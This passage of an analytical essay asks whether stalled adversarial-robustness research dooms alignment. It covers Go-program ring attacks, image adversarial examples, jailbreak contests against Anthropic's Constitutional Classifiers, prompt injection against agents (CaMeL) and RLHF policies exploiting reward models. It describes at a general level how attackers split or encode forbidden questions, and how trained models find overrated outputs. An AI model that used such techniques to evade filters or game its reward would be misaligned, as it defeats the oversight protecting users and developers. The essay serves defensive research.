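| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Variant of the ring attack | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack by a separately trained opponent | 81% | less than 5% |

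The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. The program trained over nine rounds rarely lost to the attacks it had practised against, but small variations on them still defeated it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the usual training method is at fault, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions these attacks create.

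The defences did make attacks harder when the program searched more. In the nine-round case, the attacker with the 90% win rate won only 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. When KataGo's May 2024 version searched the same amount, an attacker won 56%.

These experiments are strong evidence that superhuman average performance does not by itself make a system robust. Language models provide further evidence, since capability explained less than 10% of the differences in their resistance to attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also suggests that the most capable systems at any time may be especially likely to be vulnerable if developers have to give up some capability to gain robustness.

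But Go is poor evidence that robustness is intractable. The accuracy trade-off does not apply in the same way, because playing well and being hard to beat are the same goal. People can easily teach beginners to defend against the ring attack, so a solution to this weakness exists, but the training methods fail to find it.

### Human vision as an existence proof

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn count human vision as evidence that a robust classifier exists. People still see a panda in the altered photograph that fooled GoogLeNet. On CIFAR-10, they also seem to label attacked images much more accurately than the best model does.

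The comparison favours people, because the attacker designed those images to fool the model. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a neural network, but nobody can do this for a person's brain. Gleave and McLean therefore suggest that adversarial examples may exist for people too, but are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is poorly understood.

For everyday images, however, the correct label is largely whatever people judge it to be after looking carefully. If a small change to an image altered that judgement for most people, the old label would be debatable. A model that matched human judgement would therefore be robust in the sense that matters for labelling images, even if small changes sometimes changed its answer.

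Human vision does not show that a system can be robust without losing accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use brittle patterns that people ignore. Nor does human vision show that current training methods can produce a similar system at a reasonable cost. The human example is much weaker evidence that models can be made to resist jailbreaks, since skilled manipulators can talk people into things they should refuse.

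There is little reason, then, to start out strongly believing that robustness to small changes in images is impossible. If the initial probability that it is impossible is set at 10% or lower, the simple calculation based on ten failed years gives at least a 21% chance of a solution in the next ten. The theorems are better grounds for expecting a solution to need more data, larger models or a new training method than for expecting no solution. Whether alignment needs this kind of robustness is a separate question.

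## Second explanation: research studied the wrong threat

Most of the recorded failures on images are on one task, resisting an attacker who may change every pixel slightly. Premise 3 of the argument from stalled progress is that alignment needs this kind of robustness. If alignment needs a different kind, a stall on the image task is weaker evidence about that kind.

### Why small changes became the standard problem

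To score an attack, a researcher has to know the right answer for the attacked input. A perturbation bound limits how much the attack can change the input, so the researcher can reuse the original's label. A slightly altered photograph of a cat, for example, should still show a cat. A computer can therefore test thousands of images without a person checking them. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* adds that the problem fits into one short equation and requires no knowledge of the subject matter.

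Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small changes to inputs as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and they hoped a solution would carry over to other attacks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) recount this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which Goodfellow co-wrote. By then the best defences directly optimised the benchmark's measure, and they did not seem to carry over to other attacks.

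Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that followed the same rules. They asked which real attackers would follow those rules, and sorted attackers by what each may submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version of a given input that people cannot tell from the original | None found |
| Any altered version that keeps the original's content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
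| Anything that looks normal to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| Anything that delivers certain content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The benchmark's rules come closest to the first row. Papers often justified them with the example of a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. But someone who wants the car to miss the sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The car's designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway.

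An attacker who is allowed to submit any image can also try ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on unmodified images, as adversarial training does on CIFAR-10, make this easier. Goodfellow disagreed with part of this argument in the paper itself. He thought security depended less on the number of errors than on how easily an attacker could find and repeat them, and small changes to an image produce errors very predictably in an undefended model.

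Gilmer and colleagues also tested the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its bound. They left each digit alone and changed the background pixels as much as they liked. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries and without access to the network's internals.

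Experience with a commercial product supports the complaint. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) draw on full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. They concluded that the usual adversarial examples were not a significant concern there, because the likely attackers either could not make tiny changes to the input or had no reason to keep their changes that small. But they found that cruder attacks were more probable and just as hard to defend against.

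The benchmark is also worth taking seriously because an attacker who is allowed to submit anything can submit a slightly altered image. All else being equal, a model that fails against small changes therefore also fails against less restricted attackers. Some robustness also carries over, as Wang and colleagues' ImageNet network showed, but only to other kinds of small change.

### Bounds and certificates that miss the point

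Making the bound larger does not make the benchmark realistic, because a network trained to ignore every change within a large bound will also ignore some changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a digit classifier proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 of the brightness range. They then altered images within that bound to try to make people see a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and on only 12% of those altered by hand.

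A better measure of distance would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task, because it would let anyone label a new image by looking up the nearest labelled example. The conflict is milder for colour photographs because their bound is 8/255 (about 0.03), much smaller than 0.4, though even at that bound some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the choice of bound as a modelling assumption.

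Certificates seem to offer a way out of the cycle of broken defences, since they rule out every attack within a bound, including attacks nobody has invented. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that this is not enough to protect a deployed model. One of the main methods, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and returns the model's most common answer. No change with an ℓ2 length below r can alter that answer, where

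$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious estimate of how often the most common answer appears, and p₂ is the same for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts these shares into standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 99% and p₂ is 1%, then r is about 1.16.

This formula does not use the correct label, so an image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. A classifier that gave every input the same label would receive a certificate for all of them. Researchers avoid this problem in their experiments by using test images whose labels they know and counting only correct answers. A company running the model can't do this because it doesn't have labels for the images it receives.

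The certificate also holds only for one way of measuring change. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers changes to all 3,072 values at once only if each change is below about 5/255, which is less than the usual per-value bound. The certificate usually doesn't cover rotations of the image. Attackers who can see the certificates can also use them to learn where not to search.

Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that limited protection is better than none. They answer that users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other precautions, which would make certificates "security theater". That objection concerns how people present certificates and doesn't show that the mathematics is wrong. A deeper difficulty for alignment is that a certificate measures distance from a given input. When a language model writes a new answer to score highly with a reward model, there is no original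 from which to measure that distance.

### What alignment would need

Gleave and McLean's standard, that nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, differs from high robust accuracy in several ways. A helper model has to withstand pressure from another model's training as well as from human attackers, and that pressure can produce inputs far from normal ones. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean note that reward models still give high scores to some gibberish, which is not a slightly altered version of a good answer. The attacker also doesn't need to be sophisticated. An opponent that began with random play decisively beat the ordinary version of KataGo after 0.3% as much training time as KataGo had received.

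But many errors would be harmless. Gleave and McLean imagine a reward model for a self-driving car that gives +1 for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing. It also mistakenly gives +3 for circling the block if someone has put stickers on road signs in a certain pattern. A car trained on these rewards would waste its passengers' time whenever it encountered the stickers, but it would not crash. Robust accuracy doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones, because it counts every wrong answer equally.

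The example suggests that a reward model can make some errors and still be good enough. Suppose no reward is wrong by more than 5 points. Reaching the destination then scores at least −4 and crashing at most −5, so a car seeking the highest reward would still choose arriving over crashing. But training searches for whatever the reward model overrates most, and a single kind of crash that scored +4 would beat both circling and arriving. The reward model can be wrong about most things, but it has to score crashes reliably in every situation the car can reach.

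Outside driving, the dangerous errors are harder to list. Gleave and McLean's main candidate is a failure of corrigibility, where a system doesn't let people correct it. They think most of an AI system's small decisions matter much less. The table compares the standard image benchmark with the problem of protecting a helper model.

| | Image benchmark | Helper model in alignment | Effect on the alignment problem |
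|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | A test image with small changes | Anything the other model can produce | Harder |
| Attacker's access | Full | From a rough idea of the tests to full access | Easier if the developer can restrict access |
| Number of tries | As many as the attacker can compute | Very many during training, few at a final check | Similar in training, easier at a final check |
| Cost of one failure | One image off the score | Anything from nothing to catastrophe | Easier for small errors, harder for catastrophic ones |
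| Option to refuse | None | The helper can refuse or call in a person | Easier, though perhaps only slightly |
| Retraining after an attack | None during the test | Possible if someone notices the attack | Easier |

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would have moved image research towards the third column. Entrants would build a model that distinguished birds from bicycles and could abstain when unsure, but it had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary images. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any picture that all the human judges found unambiguous. One confident mistake would break a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win the main prize. By 2023, according to Gleave and McLean, nobody had an effective defence against unrestricted attacks outside toy settings.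 Even this very simple task, with the option to abstain, was evidently still hard when attackers could submit any unambiguous picture.

### How much refusing helps

It seems easier to notice that an image is suspicious than to label it correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the advantage is small. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels an original image, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within a distance ε. It can then be turned into a classifier that needs no option to refuse and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

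1. Run the detector on the attacked image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of that image for one the detector accepts, and use its label.

The search always succeeds, because the original lies within ε/2 of the attacked image and the detector accepts it. The label is always right, because anything the search finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original. Nobody could run this search on a real network, so the proof does not provide a practical defence. It also does not show whether detection takes less computation, but it can be used to identify implausibly good results. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best known figure was about 79%. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed.

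Refusal may be more useful when it has consequences for the attacker. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every detail of the system, and recommended that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site can ban someone after the first forbidden upload. Tramèr's theorem does not cover this benefit because it concerns an attacker who can search in private and then submit one image.

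Limits on an attacker's tries can matter a great deal for advanced systems too. The opponent that usually beat KataGo won only about 3% of games against two other strong Go programs it had not trained against. But after a few games of trial and error, a Go player on the research team could often beat one of them. A check that a model faces once is therefore much harder to fool than one it faces repeatedly. A developer who adjusts the training after each failed check and then runs the check again loses some of that protection.

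Retraining has a similar weakness, because a system that learns from attacks takes part of its training data from the attacker, who may be able to corrupt that data. Gleave and McLean think it should be easier to detect an exploit and learn to resist it than to prevent every exploit in advance, and they call this approach under-explored.

### Why language models are harder to study

Research on language models has abandoned the artificial limits that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. Jailbreakers can type anything, and the harm they seek is real. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that the new problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old ones, and that another decade of work may achieve little.

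Success is harder to define for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers, because deciding whether an answer is harmful takes more judgement than checking whether a label is wrong. Early studies searched answers for set phrases. Later ones asked another language model to decide, so what counted as harm depended on that model. The attacker's limits are also less clear. An image attack needs a limit on how much the image can change, since replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog proves nothing. Attacks on language models have no such natural limit, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt. Even so, some prompts that produce harmful text are trivial, such as asking a model to repeat a passage that the attacker has supplied.

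Researchers can't calculate good attacks on language models as they can for image models, because text changes in discrete steps and no formula for the loss captures harm. This also hurts defenders, because adversarial training works well only if a computer can generate strong new attacks as the model improves. Developers of language models instead train mostly on known attacks.

Using models as judges makes evaluations less reliable. Some judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters answers using a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same things the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

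Rando and colleagues find the same difficulties in other areas of security research. One is unlearning, which originally meant removing the influence of a particular training example, a task with exact solutions. For language models, it now means removing knowledge of a subject, such as biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Another is building models that stay safe even if an attacker retrains them. The attacker can then change the model's parameters as well as the prompt, so the search space often has about a thousand times as many dimensions.

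Rando and colleagues also discuss reasons to think the new problem might be easier. An image classifier must answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat, so the right answer depends on the input. A language model could in principle never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the input. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, so it is difficult even to define what the model must never say. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved.

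The title of their paper goes too far for the best-defended models. The time experts needed for a biological jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, which is progress against skilled attackers who adapt, not just on average. Measuring it took a fixed set of requests and people trying hard to get answers, with no need for a formal definition of harm. But Rando and colleagues are right that such tests don't show how much better an attacker could do, and that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company improved its model or only blocked the attacks it knew about.

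### Proposals for measurable problems

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) puts more of the blame on how researchers chose their goals. It attributes the lack of progress largely to researchers pursuing better benchmark numbers without rigorous tests. Schwinn and colleagues argue that work on language models risks repeating this because it mixes the question of what a model should refuse with the question of whether it keeps refusing under attack. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it.

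They propose separating the two questions. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a computer can detect far more reliably than harm in general. Or a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, so they could not mistake an attack method's failure to find it for robustness.

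Image researchers already had such a check. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always replace it entirely, so if a defence survived unlimited attacks, that suggested the test was faulty. This check does not work for language models, because automated attacks often fail even on undefended ones. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend open models, shared leaderboards and fixed versions of commercial models that researchers can test repeatedly. They note that even models with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, are still hard to make robust.

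These proposals are open to the same objection that Gilmer and colleagues raised against small pixel changes, because a defence could do well on slurs and hidden keys and still fail in use. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this danger. In their example, people discovered that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models, which automated attacks had not revealed. But they also mention that, while detectors mostly failed on images, filters that read prompts and answers have worked well against harmful requests, because text carries a meaning that a filter can examine.

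Gilmer and colleagues had suggested a compromise for images, in which researchers collect several families of changes that preserve an image's content, train a model on some and test it on the others. Such a test is still easy to score, and a defence cannot pass it by fitting one known attack. It would measure whether robustness carries over to the changes left out of training, which was the original hope for the toy problem, but it would not show that a model withstands a determined attacker.

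### What remains of premise 3

Premise 3 is too simple. Neither helper models nor most deployed systems face the threat of small pixel changes, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models. Stalled progress on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot establish that progress on alignment's robustness problem has stalled.

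Alignment's problem isn't necessarily easier. If the two problems differed only in which inputs are allowed, alignment's would be at least as hard, because an unrestricted attacker can also make small changes. Rando and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research strategy, arguing that a field that cannot solve carefully limited problems has little hope of solving broader ones. The argument fails only because alignment is also easier in other ways, since small errors are tolerable and attackers sometimes have limited access or tries. Nobody has measured whether these advantages outweigh the attacker's wider choice of inputs.

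Someone who doubts that the image record is relevant should move their forecast back towards what they would have believed without it, but no further. To be optimistic, they would need separate evidence, such as a helper model that stays reliable about catastrophic errors while another model trains against it. Whether researchers have tried hard enough to produce such evidence depends on where the field put its effort.

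## Third explanation: the right version of the problem was neglected

A field can produce thousands of papers on a problem but few on the part that matters most. If that happened with adversarial robustness, the field's poor overall record is weak evidence about what serious work on the neglected part would achieve.

### Where the research effort went

Nicholas Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, a research group there now continues the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries. By 1 September 2026, the group had added 2,806 papers, so about one in six of the combined total appeared in the latest year. The classifier also adds papers on neighbouring topics, such as detecting machine-written text.

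Neither list sorts papers by threat model, so estimates of how much work went to each one have to come from other sources. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had found more than fifty papers that followed the same small-change rules. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues wrote that research still focused largely on small bounded changes. They suggested studying attacks that people can see, attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance, and defences that adapt after deployment. These are judgements by people who knew the field well, not counts of papers by threat model.

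Language models have since drawn much of the attention, and jailbreaks are no longer neglected, at least as measured by the number of papers. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 932 papers from 2023 to mid-2026, all taken from one database of language-model attacks, and found that 712 covered jailbreaks and 192 covered prompt injection.

None of these sources has a separate count of work on helper models. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean wrote that there had been comparatively little work on the settings most relevant to alignment, meaning highly capable, general systems under realistic threat models, and that they expected easy discoveries there. They added in a footnote that people focused on existential risk had paid robustness comparatively little attention. Mainstream researchers preferred problems that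 a computer could score, so both groups may have neglected the version that alignment needs.

The easy discoveries Gleave and McLean had in mind were mostly about understanding the problem, such as measuring how robustness changes as models grow. They knew of few research directions that were both neglected and likely to solve robustness before AI transforms the economy.

### Filters trained on written rules

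Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good test of what serious effort on a less studied approach can do. Refusal training asks one model to answer every harmless request and refuse every harmful one. Constitutional Classifiers leave that model as it is and surround it with separate filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built them in four steps:

1. Developers write a "constitution", which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
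2. A language model without refusal training writes example questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Software translates, rewords and disguises the examples, partly with known jailbreak techniques, and a language model writes new attacks.
4. Developers train one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the answer.

After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can still watch an answer appear as the model writes it.

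Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

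The version the contestants attacked refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a cheaper version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It let through fewer than 5% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 86% for a model that relied on refusal training alone. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and no contestants had tried to break this version.

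People did break a version of the system soon afterwards. The Decoder (2025) reported that someone got past all eight levels in a public demonstration that February, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages. Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bug bounty, which offers prizes for finding flaws, had found one universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of contestants' prompts against systems with different layers of protection. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no refusal training and 14% against one that had it. An input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The first two rates are low partly because contestants had reworded many questions to look harmless. Even so, nearly all the protection came from the classifiers rather than from refusal training.

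### Filters that read the whole exchange

Attackers exploited the fact that each classifier checked only half of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. One is to scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long harmless text and tell the model to reassemble them. The other is to have the model answer in code words, so that the answer looks harmless to a classifier that doesn't have access to the prompt.

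These disguises also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on difficult science questions, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive worse help. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a cleverer disguise could preserve more of the model's accuracy.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of filters with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with its prompt. This was harder to fool but took 50% more computation to run. They then put a lightweight check in front of it, which examines every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones. Developers can make this first check very sensitive because a false alarm adds some computation but doesn't cause a refusal.

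In the final system the cheap check is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the protected model already computes while it writes. If ψₜ is the list of these numbers at token t, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

$$p_t=\sigma(w^{\top}\psi_t+b)$$

Here w gives each number a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

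Training the probe is awkward because the labels describe whole conversations, while the probe has to judge unfinished ones. The same harmless opening can lead to a harmful answer or a harmless one, so ordinary training would push the probe to call that opening 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get zₜ, and then weight the error at each token by

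$$a_t=\frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the tokens with the highest scores. Training then hardly penalizes the probe for treating a harmless opening as harmless, even if harm follows later, but penalizes it heavily for a confident false alarm.

When the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, the system combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's, weighting the two almost equally. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Theorists have shown that a filter without access to a model's internals can face hard limits, but the probe has that access. However, Rando and colleagues point out that researchers once hoped to detect adversarial images from a network's internal signals too, and attackers evaded those detectors.

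The next table compares four versions of the system. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts | User traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
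| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost certainly fell, but the counts of breaks are small. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance that the last one had at most one of their 14 combined breaks. The three newer systems together had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, and the chance of so few would be about 4% if they were no better than the first generation. Reading the whole exchange therefore probably helped, though the contests' rules and questions also changed. The ranking among the newer systems could easily be due to chance.

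Four of the 13 breaks of the first generation were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the original contest, where a system of the same design refused 44% of traffic. Much of the robustness in that contest evidently came from refusing too much, the same tradeoff image researchers made when they gave up clean accuracy for robustness.

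The final version refuses very little, and contestants found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. That is better than the original result, although the effort was smaller. There is reason for caution because contestants also found no universal jailbreak for the previous version, the two-stage system, but outside experts did. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that this took automated tools and a lot of work.

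### Retraining after each new attack

A developer can also concentrate on fixing each vulnerability quickly instead of trying to anticipate every attack. Staff or software spot a working jailbreak, generate many variations on it, and retrain the filter on them. Written rules make this easier, because developers can edit the constitution and produce new training data within the same process. Davies described a slower version of this loop, in which his team finds attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, reports them, and helps the companies fix them.

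With this approach, some attacks will still succeed. It works if finding a new attack takes more effort than blocking it, and if the harm done before it is blocked is tolerable. Neither condition holds against someone who finds a universal jailbreak, keeps it secret and needs it only once.

Training KataGo on known attacks failed in another way. It blocked those attacks but left an underlying weakness that new opponents could exploit. However, those opponents could practise against KataGo without limit, whereas a company that monitors its users can ban an attacker. The Go result is therefore a fair reason to doubt retraining alone, but a weaker reason to doubt retraining combined with bans.

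### More computation at answer time

Some language models reason at length before they answer, which can help them detect trick requests. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer reasoning made such models harder to attack in many, but not all, cases. The method needs no retraining against particular attacks, but it makes every answer slower and more expensive, even to harmless questions.

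In Go, looking further ahead stopped one attack on KataGo but not another. The first opponent that FAR.AI trained won 99% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead, but lost once KataGo examined 32 positions per move. The later ring attack worked even against very deep searches. Looking ahead exposes a blunder if the program correctly evaluates the positions that follow, but KataGo misjudged the ring positions, so more searching mostly repeated the mistake.

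The same limit probably applies to jailbreaks. If a model would recognise a request as harmful when it is stated plainly, thinking for longer may help it see through a disguised version. Extra time helps less when someone splits a harmful project into a series of harmless questions, because no single question reveals the harm.

### Keeping untrusted text from directing actions

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and others published in 2025, protects AI agents against prompt injection by separating planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. Another model extracts information from outside material, such as emails, but cannot take actions. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks where each piece of information may go.

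Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an order to send the user's files to a stranger. Even if the order completely fools the model that reads the email, the files stay where they are, because the plan contains no step that sends them.

The separation makes the agent less flexible. It interferes when the user asks the agent to do whatever the email requests, because the email then has to influence the plan. An attacker can still fool the reading model into producing a false summary. The design also doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's instructions as trusted.

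Gleave and McLean compare making models robust to fixing the security flaws in a program, and fault-tolerant methods to limiting the program's permissions so that a flaw causes less damage. They note that some core component must still be trustworthy, but a small component is easier to secure than a large one.

### Robust models and safe systems

A model is robust if it behaves correctly when someone tries to fool it. A system with a fragile model can still be safe if something else prevents harm after the model is fooled. The four methods combine model robustness and outside safeguards in different ways.

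| Method | Is the main model harder to fool? | What has to withstand attack | Is it investment in robustness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | No | The classifiers | Yes |
| Retraining after attacks | Only if developers retrain it as well as the filter | The process for noticing new attacks | Yes |
| More computation at answer time | Yes | The model's own judgement | Yes |
| CaMeL | No | The plan and the software's rules | Mostly no |

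Constitutional Classifiers are the case most likely to cause confusion, because they protect a fragile chatbot without making the chatbot itself more robust, but they are also neural networks that attackers target directly. Anthropic improved these filters much as researchers improved image classifiers, by training on attacked examples, enlarging the models and adding data. Sharma and colleagues found that all three helped.

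The filters have an easier job than the chatbot, since they only have to give a yes or no answer about a few subjects. They are also helper models, because they check another model's work, so money spent on them is spent on the robustness of helper models, even if the developer's budget lists it under safeguards. Counting only attempts to harden the chatbot leaves out one of the more successful investments in the field.

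CaMeL, by contrast, gets its main protection from rules that ordinary software enforces, and it would be worth having even if models never became harder to fool.

Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have protected users, but they worry that the layers hinder research. As systems become more complicated and secret, outsiders can no longer test them rigorously, and in other areas of security, keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches. Anthropic has been partly open about its own system. Sharma and colleagues explained the design to their contestants but left some details out of the published account to protect the system.

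### Early gains and survival under attack

If neglect explains the poor record, serious effort on new methods should bring fast progress at first, and the resulting defences should survive attackers who adapt to them.

Progress has been fast. Within about a year of the first paper, Anthropic had reduced refusals and cut its classifiers' compute use to 3.5% of the previous generation's, and serious breaks had probably become rarer. The 40-fold rise in the expert time needed for a biological jailbreak is also consistent with fast progress.

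But fast early gains are weak evidence for neglect, because other explanations predict them too. Early gains could come quickly even on a problem that nobody can fully solve. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose quickly at first, and Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic law implies fast early gains in any young field.

The more telling prediction is that defenses will survive attack, and so far the evidence doesn't support it. Participants in a bug bounty found a universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers, and outside experts found more for the two-stage version. The newest classifiers survived their contest, and two leading models survived FAR.AI's fixed attacks, but neither test was long or hostile enough to settle the question.

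These defences have nevertheless taken longer to break than the older ones. Tramèr and three colleagues broke all thirteen of the image defences they examined. Breaking the classifiers took large groups of people hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the successful attacks often took more than a day of work each. Part of the difference is that attackers of image defences usually know everything about the network, while the contestants were allowed to see only how the system responded to their prompts.

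Gleave and McLean had expected that narrowing the task would not make robustness much easier to achieve. They thought even a robust "injury classifier", which only has to recognise text in which someone gets hurt, would be extremely hard to build, because its solution would probably carry over to many other robustness problems. Constitutional Classifiers are similar filters for a different subject. Developers have made them much better with modest drawbacks, though they can still be broken, so Gleave and McLean may have been right about a full solution but too pessimistic about partial ones.

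Whether the early gains are enough also depends on the standard a defence has to meet. When Anthropic introduced the classifiers, it wrote that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production and that it hoped to reduce the risk from jailbreaks to an acceptable level. Early gains are enough for that goal if they keep outpacing attackers, but not for a plan that needs a filter no one can ever fool.

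For helper models in alignment, the neglect explanation is still largely untested. The people who attacked the newest classifiers made about 200,000 attempts and had to come up with most of their ideas themselves. A model in training would search automatically and could get a score after every attempt. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could write constitutions to catch misaligned models as well, but they tested only questions about weapons. A more relevant experiment would train a language model to get forbidden answers past such a classifier and measure how much training the model needs to succeed.

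## Whether alignment can succeed with models that are not robust

Premise 4 of the argument from stalled progress is that developers can align AI systems without robust models. For this to be true, a model has to learn its developers' goals during training from helper models that it may be able to fool. Developers also have to keep people from doing serious harm with the finished model, even though some jailbreaks will still work on it.

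### How training becomes an attack on the reward model

The usual way to train a language model against a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which the reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. In symbols, training looks for the main model π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer π generates, r is the reward model's score, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and answers. The search for the highest score resembles the attacker's search in Mądry's formula, but in RLHF the search is ordinary training, and no perturbation bound limits it.

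This search favors answers that the reward model overrates as much as answers that are good. Suppose one answer in a million is gibberish that the reward model rates above every good answer. A system that picks the highest-rated of ten answers will choose gibberish about once in 100,000 prompts, but one that searches ten million answers will almost certainly choose it. Reinforcement learning is more efficient than random search, because each highly rated answer makes similar answers more likely. A reward model can therefore rate nearly all answers correctly and still be a bad target for optimization.

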